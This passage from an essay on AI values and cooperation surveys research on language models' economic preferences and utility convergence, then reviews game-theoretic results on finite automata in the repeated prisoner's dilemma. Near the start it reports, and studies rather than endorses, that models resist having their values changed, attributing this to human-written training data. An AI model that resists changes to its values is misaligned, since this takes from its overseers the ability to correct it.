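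*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports another common trait, aversion to risk, which every model in its sample showed when it had to answer with a single token, before any reasoning. Aversion to risk could be useful to any agent with a limited store of grain. The models had no such store to protect, but they were trained on a great deal of text by people who did, and may have picked up the trait from that text.

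Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that the models' utilities converge because their training data overlap. If larger models learn more from the same human writing, they should become more alike in whatever that writing contains, including its attitudes. We would therefore expect models to become more similar as they become more capable, even if capability itself did not tend to produce particular values. The models' resistance to having their values changed could also come from the training data, since human writing is full of people defending what they believe.

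To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models that learned from people with different values. They could rewrite a large body of text so that its narrators praise what the original narrators condemn, without changing the facts, and train models of several sizes on it. If capability itself favors certain values, the larger models should move away from the new narrators' views and toward those of models trained on the original text. If the training data explain the convergence, models should instead agree more closely on the reversed values as they get larger.

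## Whether limits on memory make cooperation the stable choice

Language models all learned from people, so they can't show whether limits on time and memory alone would give unrelated reasoners similar values. Game theorists have studied much simpler agents that have only a few internal states and learned from nobody. Several researchers have asked whether such tight limits lead these agents to cooperate.

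### Players with a few states

Suppose two keepers each give the other one sealed sack every season. Each can cooperate by filling its sack with good grain or defect by filling it with chaff. The points in the table stand for whatever a keeper wants.

| | Neighbor cooperates | Neighbor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper cooperates | 3 each | keeper 0, neighbor 5 |
| Keeper defects | keeper 5, neighbor 0 | 1 each |

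This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single exchange, a keeper scores higher by defecting, whatever its neighbor does, so two keepers who reason this way get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

Repetition changes this, because a keeper can punish a defection later. For example, a keeper can cooperate until the neighbor first defects and then defect forever, a rule that game theorists call grim. Cheating a grim neighbor gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later season. If there is always at least an even chance of another season, the expected number of later seasons is at least one, so the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, even if the keepers have unlimited memory.

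Game theorists study such limits by replacing each player with a finite automaton, which is like a Turing machine without a tape. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Grim needs two states, and so does tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

A search through small automata finds rules like these almost at once. If the machine always starts in state 1, there are only 64 two-state tables. Four of them start by cooperating, continue as long as the partner does, and answer a first defection with a defection. After that, grim never cooperates again, while tit for tat resumes once its partner cooperates. The other two resume after one round if the partner keeps defecting, so a partner that always defects gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3. With these payoffs, those two rules don't deter cheating.

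### Ten rounds

Suppose both keepers know that they will trade exactly ten times. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. Nothing they do in round nine can change round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each keeper ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that limiting the number of states can prevent this. The table gives the most a player can get from a grim partner, depending on when the player first defects.

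| First defection | Points over ten rounds | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1 |
| Round 8 | 7 × 3 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 28 | 8 |
| Round 9 | 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 | 9 |
| Round 10 | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 10 |

Against a grim partner, a player can gain only by defecting in the last round, and this takes a machine with ten states. The partner cooperates in each of the first nine rounds, so the machine gets the same signal every time and can keep track of the round only by being in a different state in each. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the moves that followed and never defect. So if neither player can have more than nine states, two grim machines are in equilibrium, and each gets 30 points.

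A tenth state breaks this equilibrium, because each player could then gain 2 points by defecting at the end. With 1,023 states, a machine can have a separate state for every sequence of moves its partner might have made before each of the ten rounds (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 512). It can then carry out any strategy, and in every equilibrium both players defect throughout, each scoring 20 points less than in the earlier equilibrium.

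Tit for tat is less secure than grim here. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, states that tit for tat is always in equilibrium with itself if the machines have at least two states and fewer states than there are rounds. But this depends on the payoffs. With ours, an eight-state machine can cooperate for seven rounds, defect in round eight, cooperate in round nine and defect again in round ten. Tit for tat cooperates again in round ten, so the machine gets 21 + 5 + 0 + 5 = 31 points.

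### Players that can count the rounds

Players can cooperate even when they have enough memory to count the rounds. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the general theorem. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds, T, and each player's limit is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. If k is 3 and a million rounds are enough, the limits can be anywhere from 100 to 10^18 states, and counting the rounds takes only a million.

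The University of Illinois slides outline how this can work. The players begin by sending each other random messages, using their moves as the alphabet. They then even out the scores and cooperate, stopping from time to time to prove that they still remember both messages. If either player gets a message wrong, the other defects for the rest of the game. Each player is an automaton, which can remember a message only by being in a different state for each one it might have received, so being ready for every message uses up its states. To count the rounds as well, it would have to give up the states for some messages. If one of those messages arrived, it would lose far more than it could gain by defecting at the end.

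The proof is ingenious, but it's hard to imagine two strangers coming up with the scheme. The theorem also shows only that limited memory can make cooperation stable in a game of known length, not that it makes cooperation the only stable choice. Neyman proves that when both limits are large but grow slowly enough compared with the length of the game, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those of an endless game, which include the payoffs from constant defection and from many unequal arrangements.

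A limit on states is also not much like an ordinary shortage of memory, because four bits are enough for 16 states and ten bits for 1,024. A keeper that can count the sacks in a barn can count ten seasons, and Minsky expects every intelligence to learn to count. Neyman notes that people in experiments often cooperate in games of known length, but the ten-round argument can't explain this because those people can count to ten.

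Program length is a more realistic limit. According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, Lacote showed in 2005 that players can sustain cooperation in a game of known length if and only if one player's strategy has a program much shorter than the number of rounds. A thousand-bit program could meet this condition in a game of a million rounds and still count the rounds, since writing the number one million takes only 20 bits.

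### When every state has a cost

Players might also be free to use more memory but prefer to use less. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied endless games in which players choose machines to play for them. The players care about their long-run average payoff and, if two machines would give the same payoff, prefer the one with fewer states.

Even this very weak preference for simplicity undermines grim and tit for tat. When two grim machines play each other, neither ever enters its punishing state. Each player can remove that state and get the same payoff from a one-state machine that always cooperates. But then the other player can get 5 points a round by always defecting. Rubinstein compares the loss of the unused state to the way institutions and human abilities decay if nobody uses them.

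A machine can avoid this problem by using its punishing states at the start. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied equilibria that allow such an opening. With our payoffs, a three-state machine is enough. It defects twice, then cooperates, and goes back to the beginning whenever its partner's move differs from its own. Two copies lose a few points in the first two rounds and then cooperate forever. A player who always defected against this machine would get 1, 1 and 5 in a repeating cycle, an average of about 2.3. A two-state machine couldn't match the opening, because it would have only one state for defecting and its partner would defect in both of the first two rounds, so it would have to make the same next move after each.

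But Rubinstein's original definition of a solution is stricter, because it lets players replace their machines at any time. After the second round, neither player expects to use its punishing states again, so both would remove them. This rules out steady cooperation. The solutions include constant defection and taking turns, where one player defects while the other cooperates and then they swap. When they take turns, both machines keep using all their states, so neither can remove any. With our payoffs, equal turns give each player an average of 2.5 points.

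Abreu and Rubinstein found that when players prefer strategies with fewer memory states, this also limits which moves can appear together in an equilibrium. If one player makes the same move in two rounds, the other player's move must also be the same in both. Otherwise, a player would be using extra states to track a change it could detect by watching its partner. Play can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or alternate between the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates, but it can never combine all four outcomes. Many more patterns are possible without the preference for fewer states, a difference Abreu and Rubinstein call a "striking discontinuity".

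So a preference for simplicity narrows the choice, but it doesn't lead every pair of players to the same rule. This matters for strangers, because two rules that each do well against copies of themselves can do badly against each other. If the three-state machine plays tit for tat, they fall into a cycle of four rounds in which the three-state machine gets 5, 1, 1 and 0, and tit for tat gets 0, 1, 1 and 5. Both average 1.75 points per round, although either would average 3 with a copy of itself.

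### Why two tests of stability disagree

Evolution might select among these rules. A rule is evolutionarily stable if a population using it can resist a small group of newcomers using a different rule. Researchers who applied this idea to automata got opposite results.

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive. With our payoffs, this means cooperating in almost every round, which earns the pair 6 points a round. Their example of a viable machine, TAT-FOR-TIT, is a shorter version of the three-state machine, with one opening defection instead of two. If exploiting a partner earned 7 points instead of 5, taking turns exploiting each other would give a higher total than cooperating. Two copies of one machine can't take turns, because they always make the same move, but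 different machines could, and Binmore and Samuelson's result also covers populations that mix them.

Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the only stable rule is the one-state machine that always defects. He studied the same game, and in both papers the number of states matters only slightly. The conclusions differ because the two papers' tests define stability differently.

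Suppose a few grim machines enter a population that always defects. Over a long game, a grim machine averages 1 point against a defector, the same as defectors get from each other. But two grim machines average 3 points each when they meet. Binmore and Samuelson compare average payoffs over all meetings, including these rare ones, and count states only to break ties. The grim machines do better on this test, so constant defection is unstable. Volij counts states before considering the rare meetings, so the grim machines lose because they have an extra state.

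To see how the two tests differ, suppose each state a machine uses lowers its score by c points per round. If a share ε of the population is grim, a grim machine gains 2ε from meeting other grim machines and loses c for its extra state, so it does better than a defector if ε is greater than c/2. If c is a hundredth of a point, grim spreads once more than half a percent of the population uses it. Volij's order suits newcomers whose share is below c/2, and Binmore and Samuelson's suits those with a larger share.

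This explains why Binmore and Samuelson reject constant defection, but not why Volij rejects every cooperative rule. That depends on another assumption, about newcomers that do exactly as well as the existing population. In a population of the three-state machines, a newcomer that defects twice and then cooperates forever, whatever its partner does, has the same number of states and gets the same payoffs, so it can become common by chance. Volij uses the standard test, which requires the existing rule to do strictly better than any newcomer, so the three-state machine fails. Binmore and Samuelson tolerate newcomers that are only equally good. They had to, because no machine passes the strict version of their test, as Volij notes.

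The two assumptions combine to give four results. The one at the top right comes from Cooper, whose 1996 work Volij discusses.

| | Existing rule must do strictly better | Existing rule must do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| States count before rare meetings | Only constant defection is stable | Anything from constant defection to nearly full cooperation can be stable |
| States count after rare meetings | No rule is stable | Only rules that cooperate almost all the time are stable |

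Volij's main objection is to the order in which Binmore and Samuelson's test compares payoffs and memory. He describes a three-state machine that cooperates until its partner's second defection, and a two-state machine that defects until its partner cooperates and then cooperates forever. In a population of three-state machines, a player could switch to the two-state machine and get the same average payoff with less memory. Yet the three-state machine passes even the strict version of the test if these are the only two machines, because the two-state machines do badly against each other. The objection is reasonable if extra states are a real burden. But a reasoner that already remembers where it stored its grain needs very little extra memory to note that a neighbor has cheated. Recognizing the neighbor next season may be harder, and the models leave this out because each machine has only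 one partner.

### One invasion after another

The equally good newcomers are a serious problem for cooperation because they make it possible for defectors to spread. In a population of grim machines, those that always cooperate get the same payoffs and avoid the penalty for an extra state, so they spread. Once they make up about half the population, a machine that always defects does better than grim, because it gets 5 points a round from each unconditional cooperator. The defectors then increase until few unconditional cooperators are left. If enough grim machines remain to benefit from meeting one another, grim can spread again. Otherwise, the population keeps defecting.

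García and van Veelen explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that for every equilibrium, some sequence of newcomers can overturn it. If the set of possible strategies is unlimited, populations keep moving between equilibria with different amounts of cooperation. Even constant defection is vulnerable if a machine's extra states carry no penalty. A machine that defects first and then copies its partner scores as well among constant defectors as they do, so it can become common by chance. Tit for tat can then enter, because the two machines take turns defecting against each other and average 2.5 points a round.

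A population can't leave defection this way if each state a machine has lowers its payoff. The copying machine has a state that it never uses among defectors, so it does slightly worse than they do and can't become common. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, studied populations in which more successful rules spread. He found that if everyone uses the same rule, the population is sure to recover from small disturbances only if that rule is to defect forever.

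Volij found the same thing in a model of learning. Each member of a population sees which machines a sample of fewer than half of the others used in the previous round, and adopts a best reply, choosing at random if there are several. With any fixed limit on the number of states, the whole population eventually defects permanently. This happens because at some point everyone adopts, by chance, a machine whose moves don't depend on its partner's, and the best reply to such a machine is to defect.

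But these models assume that nobody makes mistakes. If machines sometimes defect by accident, their partners have a reason to keep the punishing states. Volij reports that Fudenberg and Maskin studied a version with mistakes in 1990 and found that cooperation was the only stable outcome, given certain assumptions about what players believe about mistakes. Real reasoners make mistakes, and tit for tat takes little memory, so the models that favor constant defection are probably too pessimistic about them. Even so, the result depends on details that could easily differ between two lineages, such as how often newcomers appear and how many resources memory takes.

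### Partners who can answer back

When these models favor cooperation, they favor it only between players who will meet again and can respond to a defection. Like Gauthier's theory, they give a player no reason to cooperate with a neighbor that is too weak to retaliate or can't remember who cheated it.

A large difference in memory matters too. Neyman describes results by Ben-Porath on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one keeper hides its grain in one of two pits each night, and a thief guesses which. If the keeper is a large automaton with n states and the thief has somewhat more than 2^n, the thief can work out the keeper's pattern and eventually find the grain almost every night. A thief whose advantage is much less than exponential gains almost nothing from it in the long run. An exponential advantage in states can require little memory, since a machine with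 1,024 states has ten bits of memory and one with 2^1,024 states has 128 bytes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker player can still guarantee itself 1 point a round by defecting.

Even reliable cooperation between equals wouldn't show that they share a final value, since the keeper and the spoiler could both play tit for tat. In the evolutionary versions, points determine how fast a rule spreads and needn't correspond to anything anyone wants. Selection may sometimes turn a useful habit such as honesty into a final value, but these models can't represent that change because an automaton's table lists only moves.

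An observer could learn more from cases where a keeper gains nothing by cooperating. If a keeper can count the seasons, knows this one is the last, and still fills its sack with good grain for its neighbor, it may care about the neighbor, or it may be following a habit from longer relationships. A better test would be to tell it plainly that the neighbor can never reward or punish it, and see whether it still sends good grain.
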